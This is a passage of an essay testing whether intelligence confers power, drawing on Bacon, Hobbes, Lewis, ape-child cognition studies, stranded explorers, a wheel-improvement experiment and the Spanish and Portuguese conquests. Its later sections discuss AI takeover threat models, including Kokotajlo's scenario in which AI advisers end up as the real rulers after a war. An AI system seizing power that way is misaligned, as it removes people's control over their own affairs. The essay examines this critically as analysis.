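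His own examples make the separation less clear. In the same aphorism, Bacon wrote that printing, gunpowder and the magnet had changed the world more than any empire, religious sect or star. Gunpowder did so by changing warfare, and the magnetic compass helped European soldiers as well as merchants cross the Atlantic. Yet Bacon also claimed that discoveries bring benefits without harming anyone. To those who worried about misuse, he replied that people can also misuse courage, wealth and intelligence. He added that "sound reason and true religion" would govern the new powers, but the history of gunpowder already gave reason to doubt this.

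### Hobbes and the small power of the sciences

The exact words *scientia potentia est* first appeared in 1668, in the Latin version of *Leviathan* by Thomas Hobbes, who had been Bacon's secretary as a young man. The sentence continues *sed parva*, so in full it means that knowledge is a power, but a small one.

In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". This is power to act, but many of the means he listed work through other people. He counted riches, reputation and friends as powers because they help a man get more power. He included success because it gives a man a reputation for wisdom or good luck, which makes others fear him or rely on him. He also included eloquence because it looks like prudence.

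The sciences rank low on this list because few people have them, and only those who know a science well can recognise it in others. If two engineers disagree about whether a bridge will stand, a king who knows no engineering may well follow the better speaker. LitCharts' *Chapter 10*, a study guide, adds that Hobbes did regard making weapons of war as power. He called science the "true Mother" of such arts, but the craftsman brings them into the world.

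Hobbes accepted that knowledge is useful. In *De Corpore* (1655) he wrote that "The end of knowledge is power", as Bacon might have. The two positions are compatible, because knowledge can greatly increase what a society can do while adding very little to the influence of the person who has it. For example, a mathematician who works out how to aim cannon makes the king's army stronger, but the king still commands it.

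Bacon's career fits this account. He thought that collecting the facts for his new science would be a "royal work", too expensive for a private person. Prospect describes how he appealed to James I with wildly flattering dedications, much as a modern entrepreneur might approach an investor. His learning also did not save him from being dismissed for corruption.

Hobbes's reason is weaker now than it was in 1651. Medical licences and university degrees let people recognise expertise that they could not judge for themselves, and governments appoint scientific advisers partly because of these credentials. But an adviser's influence still comes from other people's trust, which confirms Hobbes's main point. In this respect, Patel's view that power depends mainly on authority and trust is an old one.

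### Knowledge compared with intelligence

Replacing "knowledge" with "intelligence" in Bacon's maxim changes its meaning, because the two differ in ways that affect who gains power from them.

People can write knowledge down and pass it on. A retiring surgeon can leave her successors a textbook, but not her quickness in an emergency. (Computer programs are an exception, since copying a program copies its abilities too.) Knowledge therefore accumulates over generations even if nobody becomes more intelligent. It can also matter more than individual intelligence. For example, European explorers starved in places where local people knew how to find plenty to eat.

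Knowledge adds to the power to act of everyone who shares it, but keeping it secret can also give its owner power over others. Suppose a farmer discovers that rotating crops improves the harvest. If he tells his neighbours, they all have more food and he gains no advantage over them. If he keeps it secret, he may eventually be able to buy their land. Intelligence is more like secret knowledge, because nobody can give it away. If intelligence does help people to win contests, the advantage should last longer than one based on knowledge that others can learn from a book.

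Bacon thought that the main shortage was of facts, and that if somebody could simply tell researchers the fact in each case, they would discover all the causes in only a few years. He would therefore have doubted that more intelligent people discover more causes. A defender of "intelligence is power" needs that premise to argue from Bacon's maxim that intelligence gives power indirectly, through knowledge of causes. Intelligence cannot easily replace the facts Bacon had in mind. However able a doctor is, she cannot work out the long-term effects of a new drug by thought alone, and a trial takes as long as the patients take to respond.

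But people also differ in how much they learn from the same facts. Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets, but Johannes Kepler found in those records that Mars moves in an ellipse, which he published in 1609, eleven years before Bacon's book. So the indirect argument works best where nobody has managed to interpret plentiful observations, and worst where the observations still have to be made.

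Even where it works, the argument leads only to power over nature. Reaching domination takes a further argument.

### Lewis's objection

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, made the best-known argument of that kind in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He held that what people call man's power over nature is really some people's power over others, with nature as the instrument.

Lewis's examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Those who own or sell aeroplanes and radios can withhold them from everyone else, and the same inventions make people targets for bombs and propaganda. Contraception gives the living power over future generations by letting them decide who will exist. Lewis thought that any power over nature must be a power some people hold over others, so he was not complaining about misuse, which better morals might cure. In the extreme case,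 a few hundred planners with a perfect science of psychology and heredity could make their descendants into whatever they pleased, and would then rule billions of people not yet born.

Some of Bacon's writing supports Lewis. Bacon said that his method covered ethics and politics as well as natural science, and that he would draw up tables for anger and fear as he had for heat. If knowing the cause of heat provides a rule for heating things, the same should hold for fear, and the rule would be one for frightening people.

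Lewis was less fair about Bacon's motives. In a passage quoted by the journal *The New Atlantis*, he compared Bacon to Marlowe's Faustus, who wants "gold and guns and girls" rather than truth. But Bacon wrote that contemplating things as they are is worthier than all the fruits of invention. In the preface to his *Great Instauration*, in the fourth volume of *The Works of Francis Bacon*, he asked readers to seek knowledge "for the benefit and use of life," not for superiority or power, and to govern it in charity. This clears Bacon of greed but does not answer Lewis's argument, which also applies to well-meaning people.

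A better defence is that Lewis's conclusion is too general. An invention gives some people power over others only if they can withhold it from those others or use it against them. Salt, sugar and clean water in the right proportions can save a person who is dying of cholera. Anyone who knows the recipe can mix it at home, so no owner can easily withhold it, and it is useless as a weapon. It therefore gives people power over a disease without giving anyone much power over other people. Bombers are different because they are expensive and can be used on people without their consent.

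We can test this defence against Salomon's House. Its members decide which discoveries to publish, swear to conceal the rest, and keep some even from the state. As The New Atlantis describes it, the House watches the outside world, hides its own work and has unquestioned political power. The scholar Robert Faulkner concluded that Bensalem's peace depends on a terrifying political machine. The journal's essay replies that the story is a fable rather than a plan for the future, although Bacon's chaplain, who published it, called it a model for a real college. Whatever Bacon intended, the House rules partly because it keeps secrets. Bacon also inspired the founders of the Royal Society, but its secretary started a scientific journal in 1665, and its members never ruled England.

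Publishing a discovery solves only part of the problem. Everyone may know how broadcasting works, but only someone with a transmitter can broadcast propaganda. The owner need not understand radio waves, just as a soldier can fire a musket without knowing chemistry. Lewis's argument is therefore strongest where expensive equipment is controlled by a few people, who need not be the discoverers or the most intelligent people.

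## Human children, apes and stranded explorers

The best-known argument that intelligence brings power is a comparison between people and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than people of the same weight, yet their survival depends on what people do with the forests. Proponents attribute this power to human intelligence because the most striking difference between the two species is in their brains. If machines exceeded people in intelligence as people exceed chimpanzees, they might decide our fate in the same way.

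Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, gave an early version of the comparison in his essay "The Power of Intelligence". *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum post, mentions that he also used it in 2017 to answer François Chollet. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat it in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note that humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees won none. They argue that something about human brains made this possible, and that it matters whether or not anyone can define it, just as a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry.

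Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean what a mind can do, above all how well it predicts and steers the world, rather than any process inside it. This makes "humans have power because they are intelligent" nearly true by definition. But they also make a factual claim, that human power comes from something in human brains rather than from human hands or numbers. We need to know what that something is to know whether a machine could gain power over people in the same way.

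They also answer critics, such as the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who object that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they agree, and also accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they reply that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet there is still a clear gap between people and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and people.

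The reply is sound but limited. One mind can rank below another without a single scale, as C ranked below A in the earlier example of three minds. But a gap can be real even if no one knows which abilities produce it, and even if there is no room for a similar gap above us.

### Two-year-olds and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to find out what the gap consists of. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school.

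Herrmann and colleagues thought that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these to acquire most of their other skills. If so, young children should be about level with apes at dealing with objects but well ahead at dealing with people. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should instead lead by about as much on every kind of task.

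In the physical tasks, subjects had to follow a hidden reward as it moved, choose the larger of two amounts, and work out causes, for instance from the noise a hidden reward made. In the social-learning tasks, an adult showed how to solve a simple problem whose solution was not obvious. The communication tasks involved gestures, and the "theory of mind" tasks required subjects to follow someone's gaze or work out what they were trying to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

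| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The children and chimpanzees scored equally well on physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues thought this strongly supported their hypothesis and did not support the idea that humans differ from apes only in general intelligence.

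The contrast depends partly on how the scales are weighted. Each total is the average of three scales, regardless of how many trials each scale had. The social-learning scale had only three trials, and without it the children's lead on social tasks falls from 38 points to 20. The tie on causality depends on a single trial in which the subject had to use a stick to reach a reward, which 74 per cent of the chimpanzees managed, compared with 23 per cent of the children. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, and without the stick trial their lead on physical tasks as a whole rises from zero to about 5 points. Their social lead is still much larger than their physical lead after these changes, but the difference is smaller.

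Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's advantage on those three tasks and offered another explanation for it. Humans may be better at understanding causes they cannot see, such as other people's thoughts. On that reading, the special human ability is a kind of reasoning that applies to both people and objects.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the children dealt with an adult of their own species, with a parent in the room, while the apes dealt with a human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks found no sign that apes did better with another ape as partner. They also measured how readily each subject approached new people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness didn't correlate with social scores in any of the three species. This makes nervousness an unlikely explanation, but chimpanzees may still find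 a human demonstration harder to follow than children do.

Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children still had most of their mental growth ahead of them. A defender of general intelligence could say that social skills develop first in humans and that a fair test would compare adults. But adults' scores would include what others had taught them at school or in a trade. Herrmann and colleagues chose two-year-olds to avoid this, but no choice of age solves both problems.

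They also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks of this kind but better on social ones. Dogs have gained no power from this, so skill at reading human signals cannot be enough by itself.

### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

Two explanations of human success correspond roughly to the hypotheses that Herrmann and colleagues compared. John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", and Steven Pinker later defended the idea. A niche is the way a species gets what it needs to live. On this account, other animals have minds suited to particular problems, while humans can reason about cause and effect in situations their ancestors never met. They can work out how an animal will behave or how a poison works, and design a trap or a weapon accordingly. They also learn from each other, so they don't each have to make the same discovery.

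Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that humans succeed mainly by learning from others. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Instead, each generation inherits methods from the last and makes small improvements. After many generations the methods are better than anything one person could have invented, and those who use them may not know why they work.

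| | Cognitive niche | Cultural niche |
|---|---|---|
| Where good tools come from | People work out what will do the job | Small changes, accidents and new combinations add up over generations |
| What users understand | Why the tool works | Often only how to make and use it |
| Able strangers in a new habitat | They should find ways to live there | They should fail unless local people teach them |
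| A small group whose experts die | The survivors should reinvent what they need | The skills may stay lost |

Defenders of the cognitive niche need not accept such strong versions of the last two predictions. They agree that knowledge accumulates, so they can agree that one group cannot rediscover all of it in a few years. The disagreement is mainly about how much this accumulation depends on understanding and how much on faithful copying.

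One argument from Boyd and colleagues counts against a simple link between intelligence and power. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far cleverer than opossums, yet none of these animals has spread across the world as humans have. The ability to build up knowledge over generations, however, changes abruptly between apes and humans. Neanderthals also count against a simple link, because their brains were about as large as ours but they never settled the Arctic, Australia or the Americas.

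Other evidence concerns how people learn. When an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some pointless steps, children copy everything, while chimpanzees mostly skip those steps and get the reward more efficiently. Copying everything is a good policy for someone who cannot tell which steps matter, even if it wastes effort in the laboratory. In Fiji, women avoid certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which protects them from dangerous toxins. They all observe the same taboos but explain them differently, so the practice does not depend on a shared understanding of why it helps.

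### Franklin, Burke and Wills

Boyd and colleagues cite as evidence what they call the "lost European explorer experiment", in which explorers starve after being stranded where local people live well. This is a rough test of the cognitive niche hypothesis, because the explorers and the local people have the same kind of brain but have learnt different things.

Their main example is Sir John Franklin, who left Britain in 1845 to find a sea route around the north of Canada. He had two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and when food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. They all died of starvation and scurvy, and perhaps partly of lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years.

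Living in the Arctic takes a great deal of knowledge. In winter, a Netsilik hunter opened the hard cover over a seal's breathing hole, smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He then laid some down over the opening and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. His harpoon had a detachable head on a line of braided sinew, so that he could hold the seal until it tired. To stay warm, he needed clothes made from caribou skin taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Franklin's men failed to work all this out in the two years they had.

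The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the route Franklin had been looking for.

Boyd and colleagues cite the expedition of Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills as a similar case. They left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. Burke and Wills went ahead from a camp on Cooper Creek with John King and Charles Gray, and almost reached the north coast in February 1861. Gray died on the way back. The other three arrived at the camp on 21 April 1861, hours after the men waiting for them had given up and left.

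The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave the explorers fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with spore cases that can be ground into flour. Relations broke down after Burke fired his gun to drive some of them off. The explorers had seen people grind nardoo and began to collect and grind it themselves. Wills recorded that they were eating large amounts of it but still getting weaker. He and Burke died around the end of June. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party found him in September.

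Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, which may explain the explorers' weakness. Local preparation methods probably removed much of the danger, and the explorers may have copied the grinding but missed another step. If so, they made the mistake that a child avoids by copying every step. Nobody can now confirm this explanation. The explorers were already exhausted and short of other food, and scurvy may also have contributed. Lack of knowledge was not the only reason they starved, since they could have gone on accepting food from people who had the knowledge, as King did.

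Franklin's men might have been too numerous to feed themselves there, even with good harpoons. He had about 130 men, whereas Amundsen had only six with him and the Inuit of the region lived in small groups. Boyd and colleagues themselves describe the land as unproductive even by Arctic standards.

Despite these complications, the cases show that an adult human brain is not enough to live in an unfamiliar place. The brain still matters, since Amundsen learnt in two winters what no chimpanzee could have learnt from the same teachers in a lifetime.

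The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence in some ways, because they were living in their own homeland. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They remembered that these things existed but could not make them, and their population fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how to make the tools, they adopted them at once, and the population grew again.

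### The wheel experiment

People sometimes improve their tools too, but it is rarely clear from historical cases whether they understood the improvements. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues published an experiment designed to measure improvement and understanding separately.

They used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards the hub or the rim. The wheel is easier to set spinning, and so rolls faster, when the weights are near the hub. It also starts faster if the weights are placed unevenly, so that the heavier part begins high on the right side. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, even students of physics and engineering found the problem hard.

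French university students worked in chains of five, with each student representing one generation. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two arrangements and their results to the next student. Afterwards the students took a ten-question test, in which they judged which of two wheels would get down the track first.

Over 14 chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. This closed more than two-thirds of the gap between the first generation's speed and the maximum possible, about 154. The average test score hardly changed, going from 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation to 4.5 in the fifth. In another 14 chains, students also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked for the next student to read, which made little difference to either speed or understanding. Many theories covered only one of the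 two factors, and students who read one of these explored fewer arrangements and learnt less about the other factor.

Derex's claim to Scientific American that the students "had no clue about why it works" is too strong. Each test question offered three answers (the first wheel, the second or no difference), so someone guessing would have got about 3.3 right. Olivier Morin, a researcher who took no part in the study, praised it but pointed out that the students had not tinkered at random. They avoided arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel, which suggests that they understood something about it from the start.

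In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a team in Lyon that included François Osiurak objected to the test because one of its three answers, "no difference", was never right. Students might have expected each answer to be right about equally often and so have repeatedly chosen "no difference", which could have hidden a real gain in understanding. The team built its own copy of the wheel, wrote two tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. In their version, understanding rose along with speed.

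Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the wheel experiment a third time in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. Wheel speed rose again, while scores on the ten-question test rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed. But the researchers also graded the participants' written theories, which improved over the first four generations. Participants with better theories tended to build faster wheels. The researchers concluded that the original test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

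Their own measure also has a weakness. Each participant after the first had read the previous participant's theory, so someone could write a better theory partly by copying it. And since both theories and wheels improved down the chain, the two would tend to correlate even if neither affected the other.

All three teams found that wheels got faster as people passed on their results. They disagree about whether understanding also grew, and the answer seems to depend on how it is measured. Even if it did, the first result would still show that a group can improve a device faster than its members' test scores improve. Derex and Boyd later wrote that they had never claimed that culture grows without reasoning, so the two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

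A wheel with two relevant factors is also much simpler than a bow, and students at a computer screen differ from hunters who have handled tools since childhood. Boyd expects harder tasks to favour culture even more. He cites a 2015 experiment in which people had to build virtual totem poles with tools that made other tools. People who could learn from others had a larger advantage over people who worked alone when the task was more complicated.

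*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues, in reply to Derex, that understanding should matter most when conditions change. A person who has only memorised a technique can keep using it while everything stays the same, but if the usual material runs out, she will often need to know why the technique worked to adapt it. Simple technologies may also need reasoning to get started. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, an experiment on basket-making, beginners planned and built their first baskets, and those who worked alone improved their designs from one attempt to the next.

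Greenland's kayak rudder came partly from one hunter's reasoning about causes and partly from an accident that others recognised and kept. In 1824 an Inuit hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to fire a gun from his kayak, but it swung off course before he could aim. Trailing a line behind it failed, so he fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder, but this worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, made even cruder rudders and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders turned out to keep the kayak steady, and hunters went on improving them for fifty years.

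### The abilities that culture needs

Culture may explain more of human success than individual cleverness does, but something must still explain why humans have so much culture and chimpanzees so little. People have tried to raise chimpanzees as humans, and Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that it did not work. The chimpanzees were surrounded by human knowledge but could use little of it. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right to locate the difference in the brain, even if the important part of that difference is an ability to learn from others.

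That ability has to be more than a readiness to copy. Suppose hunters can find out for themselves which ice is safe. The knowledge is worth 10 to each hunter, but the effort of getting it takes away 3, which leaves 7. A hunter who copies avoids that effort. While copying is rare, he nearly always copies someone who has checked the ice, so he gets almost 10. As copying spreads, hunters increasingly copy other copiers, whose knowledge is out of date once the ice changes. Copying keeps spreading until copiers are right only seven times in ten. They then get 7 on average, the same as hunters who check the ice themselves, and the group is no better off than if nobody had copied.

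Boyd and colleagues use models of this kind to criticise the view that culture helps simply by making knowledge easier to acquire. In their account, culture makes a group more successful only if it also helps the group produce better knowledge. This could happen if people copy only when a problem is too hard to solve alone, improve on what their teachers have achieved, or compare several teachers and copy the most successful. Each of these strategies requires some judgement, though less than inventing a good bow from scratch.

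Culture probably also made brains larger. Once there was a lot of useful knowledge to learn, people whose brains could store and use more of it had an advantage, and their descendants could then add to that knowledge. Högberg and colleagues likewise conclude that social learning and causal reasoning evolved together. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether intelligence or culture gave humans their power, because it came from the two in combination.

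Whether this counts as intelligence bringing power depends on the definition of intelligence. A definition that includes the ability to learn from other people would cover the human advantage quite well. A definition limited to solving new problems without help would leave out a large part of it, as would a test that each person takes alone. Even under the broader definition, the power came slowly, since people with brains much like ours lived as foragers for tens of thousands of years.

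### Whether machines could open a similar gap

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) uses this history to reject the comparison of the gap between people and machines to the gap between chimpanzees and people. He calls the difference in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans a "zero-to-one difference" that cannot be repeated. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and next to no accumulated culture. People already have both, so a machine could not have the same kind of advantage over us.

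This is a good objection to treating the step from chimpanzee to human as the first in a series of similar steps, but it doesn't show that later differences must be small. An industrial country can do vastly more than a band of foragers, although both have language and culture and no difference in brains explains the gap.

The cultural explanation may even give more reason to take AI seriously. If people owe their power to storing knowledge and passing it on, machines that did this better could gain a collective advantage even if none of them was a genius. Copying a program also copies its abilities, so a company could run many equally skilled copies. If one copy found a better method, its developers could give that method to all the others. The method would not be lost when an expert died, as the Polar Inuit's knowledge of kayak building was.

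However, the model of the hunters also applies to programs. A thousand identical copies with the same knowledge share the same mistakes, and they know no more than one copy until some of them learn something new. Learning it can be slow, as with drug trials. The copies also don't share discoveries automatically, because what a language model works out during one job is lost unless someone saves it in notes or uses it to train the model again.

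People would also be in a better position than chimpanzees, which cannot read a chemistry textbook, even a freely available one. A person can use a drug or a proof that a machine has found, and can often learn how it works, if the machine or its owner shares the discovery and someone can explain it in terms people understand.

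## Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century

Chimpanzees and people differ too much for a comparison between them to show whether a small advantage is enough for one group to prevail over another. In the sixteenth century, small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese gained power over far larger societies of people with the same kind of brain. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that an AI system with modest advantages might do the same.

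### Kokotajlo's argument

Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire in central Mexico, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire in the Andes, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each usually commanded about a thousand Europeans or fewer. All three were still learning about the places they attacked and had to deal with rivals among their own countrymen. Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents.

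Kokotajlo doubts that technology fully explains the conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. He also thinks it unlikely that one corner of Europe produced so many brilliant commanders at once. He guesses that the conquistadors were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. The people they attacked had never dealt with such invaders.

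Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI system could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. He suggests better military software and persuasion might be enough, without any new physical technology. In one of his scenarios, a group of people with AI advisers defeats a group without them, and by the end of the war the advisers are the real rulers. He also expects that AI systems could take over while competing fiercely with one another, as the conquistadors did.

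He wrote that he was not a historian and that the cases were suggestive but proved nothing about AI. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he removed the limit after reading three long histories. In a follow-up post, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he predicted what he would find in one of these histories, by the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott, and then recorded how his predictions turned out.

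Prescott was an unfortunate choice for this kind of check. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books, most of which try to correct the tradition Prescott represents. Dyck considers it misleading even to ask how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires, because the Spaniards had so much help.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés sailed from Cuba early in 1519 without proper authority. The historian Matthew Restall puts Cortés's force at 450 men, but Bernard Grunberg (2022), in *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, a hostile review of one of Restall's books, says there were nearly 600. They were heading for Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, on an island in a lake. Estimates of its population range from 60,000 to more than 200,000.

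On the way, they entered the territory of Tlaxcala, a state that had stayed outside the Aztec empire for decades. Its warriors and their Otomi allies fought the Spaniards in September 1519, then joined them. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), writes that the Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the land.

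It is unclear whether the Spaniards or their Tlaxcalan allies were leading. Cañizares-Esguerra, in a review of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, reports that only 250 Spaniards were left to enter the Aztec capital, and that the Tlaxcalans chose their route, which included a detour to Cholula. That city had recently deserted Tlaxcala for the Aztecs, and the allies massacred its lords. Cortés told his king that he had prevented treachery, but Restall believes that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre to punish Cholula.

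The emperor Moctezuma received the Spaniards in Tenochtitlan in November. According to the traditional account, Cortés soon took him prisoner and ruled through him for months. Restall denies this and thinks Moctezuma kept the Spaniards as curiosities, near his zoo. Grunberg replies that many documents from witnesses record Moctezuma's imprisonment.

In spring 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and took over his men. Meanwhile, the Spaniards he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died during the fighting. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards and their allies fled the city with heavy losses.

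Without Tlaxcala, the expedition would probably have ended there. The Tlaxcalans took in the survivors, and over the following months other cities joined them, as did part of the ruling family of Texcoco, which had been one of the Aztecs' main partners. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. A shipbuilder with the Spaniards had 13 small warships built for use on the lake. The siege began in May 1521, and the city fell on 13 August.

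Kokotajlo writes that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Kokotajlo's figures for the later siege put about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies against between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztec warriors, so Spaniards made up about one per cent of their own side. Depending on which estimates are right, the ratio may have been anywhere from nearly four to one in the defenders' favour to five to two in the attackers' favour.

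### Peru from 1532

An epidemic, probably smallpox, spread south from the Spanish settlements and reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It probably killed the emperor, Huayna Capac, in the 1520s. His sons Huascar and Atahualpa then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 men. Pizarro had consulted Cortés beforehand, whereas the Incas apparently knew nothing of the conquest of Mexico.

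Atahualpa let the Spaniards pass his mountain defences and came to meet them in the town of Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards had hidden around the square. They opened fire, charged on horseback, killed much of the retinue and captured the emperor. His army was nearby but did not attack, perhaps for fear of getting him killed.

For months Atahualpa gave orders from captivity while his subjects collected a ransom in gold and silver. Pizarro took the ransom and had Atahualpa executed in 1533. He then marched on Cuzco, the Inca capital, with the support of Atahualpa's enemies, and made Huascar's half-brother Manco the new emperor. Other peoples also joined the Spaniards. Dyck mentions thousands of Cañari warriors who accompanied one of Pizarro's captains in the north.

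In 1536 Manco rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and he withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. They destroyed the last Inca state only in 1572, forty years after they had captured the emperor Atahualpa in one afternoon.

### Albuquerque's ports

Albuquerque wanted to control Indian Ocean sea trade and did not try to conquer the empires around it. He took Goa in 1510, lost it within months and retook it the same year. He captured Malacca, a rich trading city near modern Singapore, in 1511, and secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and received more help from home than Cortés or Pizarro did.

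Afonso de Albuquerque's enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo thinks that the Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and guns. The Portuguese also exploited local quarrels. At Goa, for example, a Hindu sea captain named Timoji encouraged the attack and supplied men.

Albuquerque's success is less surprising given that he was trying to capture ports. A fleet can choose which port to attack, concentrate its guns there and bring in supplies by sea. A ruler with a large inland kingdom could lose a port and still keep almost everything he had, so he had less reason than the Aztecs to fight to the end.

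### Steel, smallpox and allies

Restall is the best-known critic of the story that a few brilliant Spaniards conquered the Americas. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he argues that Black and indigenous fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that indigenous people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. According to a short review of the book, he also points out that Cortés owes his reputation largely to his own letters to the king. Such letters were formal reports in which conquerors exaggerated their achievements in the hope of a reward.

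Grunberg agrees that smallpox and thousands of allies were important, but thinks Restall gives Cortés too little credit. In his view, Cortés quickly saw that many of the Aztecs' subjects were close to revolt, and deliberately built a coalition from them. He asked his captains' opinions but made the final decisions himself. Both historians could be partly right, since Cortés and the Tlaxcalans could each have been using the other.

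Equipment gave the Spaniards a clear advantage in battle, though writers disagree about which equipment mattered most. Restall thinks it was the long steel sword. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), the art historian Samuel Edgerton objects that Restall underrates mounted lancers, against whom the Aztecs and Incas had no effective defence. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo ranked horses first in both wars, followed by steel armour, but thought the warships on the lake might have been necessary for victory in Mexico.

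Even with this equipment, Cortés could not hold Tenochtitlan in June 1520, when he had more Spaniards than ever before. The advantage also shrank as the Spaniards' opponents learnt. The archaeologist Alan Covey describes, in one of the books that Dyck reviews, how the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

The main objection to Kokotajlo's essay came from Matthew Barnett, one of his readers, who argued that epidemics had destroyed the American empires and that Spanish technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. He added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the nineteenth century because Africans had immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo answered that if disease kept Europeans out of Africa by killing them, the delay doesn't show that their other advantages were too small for conquest.

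He also replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. Albuquerque's success shows that Europeans could win without an epidemic, but seizing ports is so different from conquering the Aztec Empire that it reveals little about whether Cortés could have won without one. A better reply is that smallpox killed Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies as well as Aztecs, and reached the capital only after he had controlled it for months. However, if Restall is right that Moctezuma was never a prisoner, Cortés controlled very little before the epidemic.

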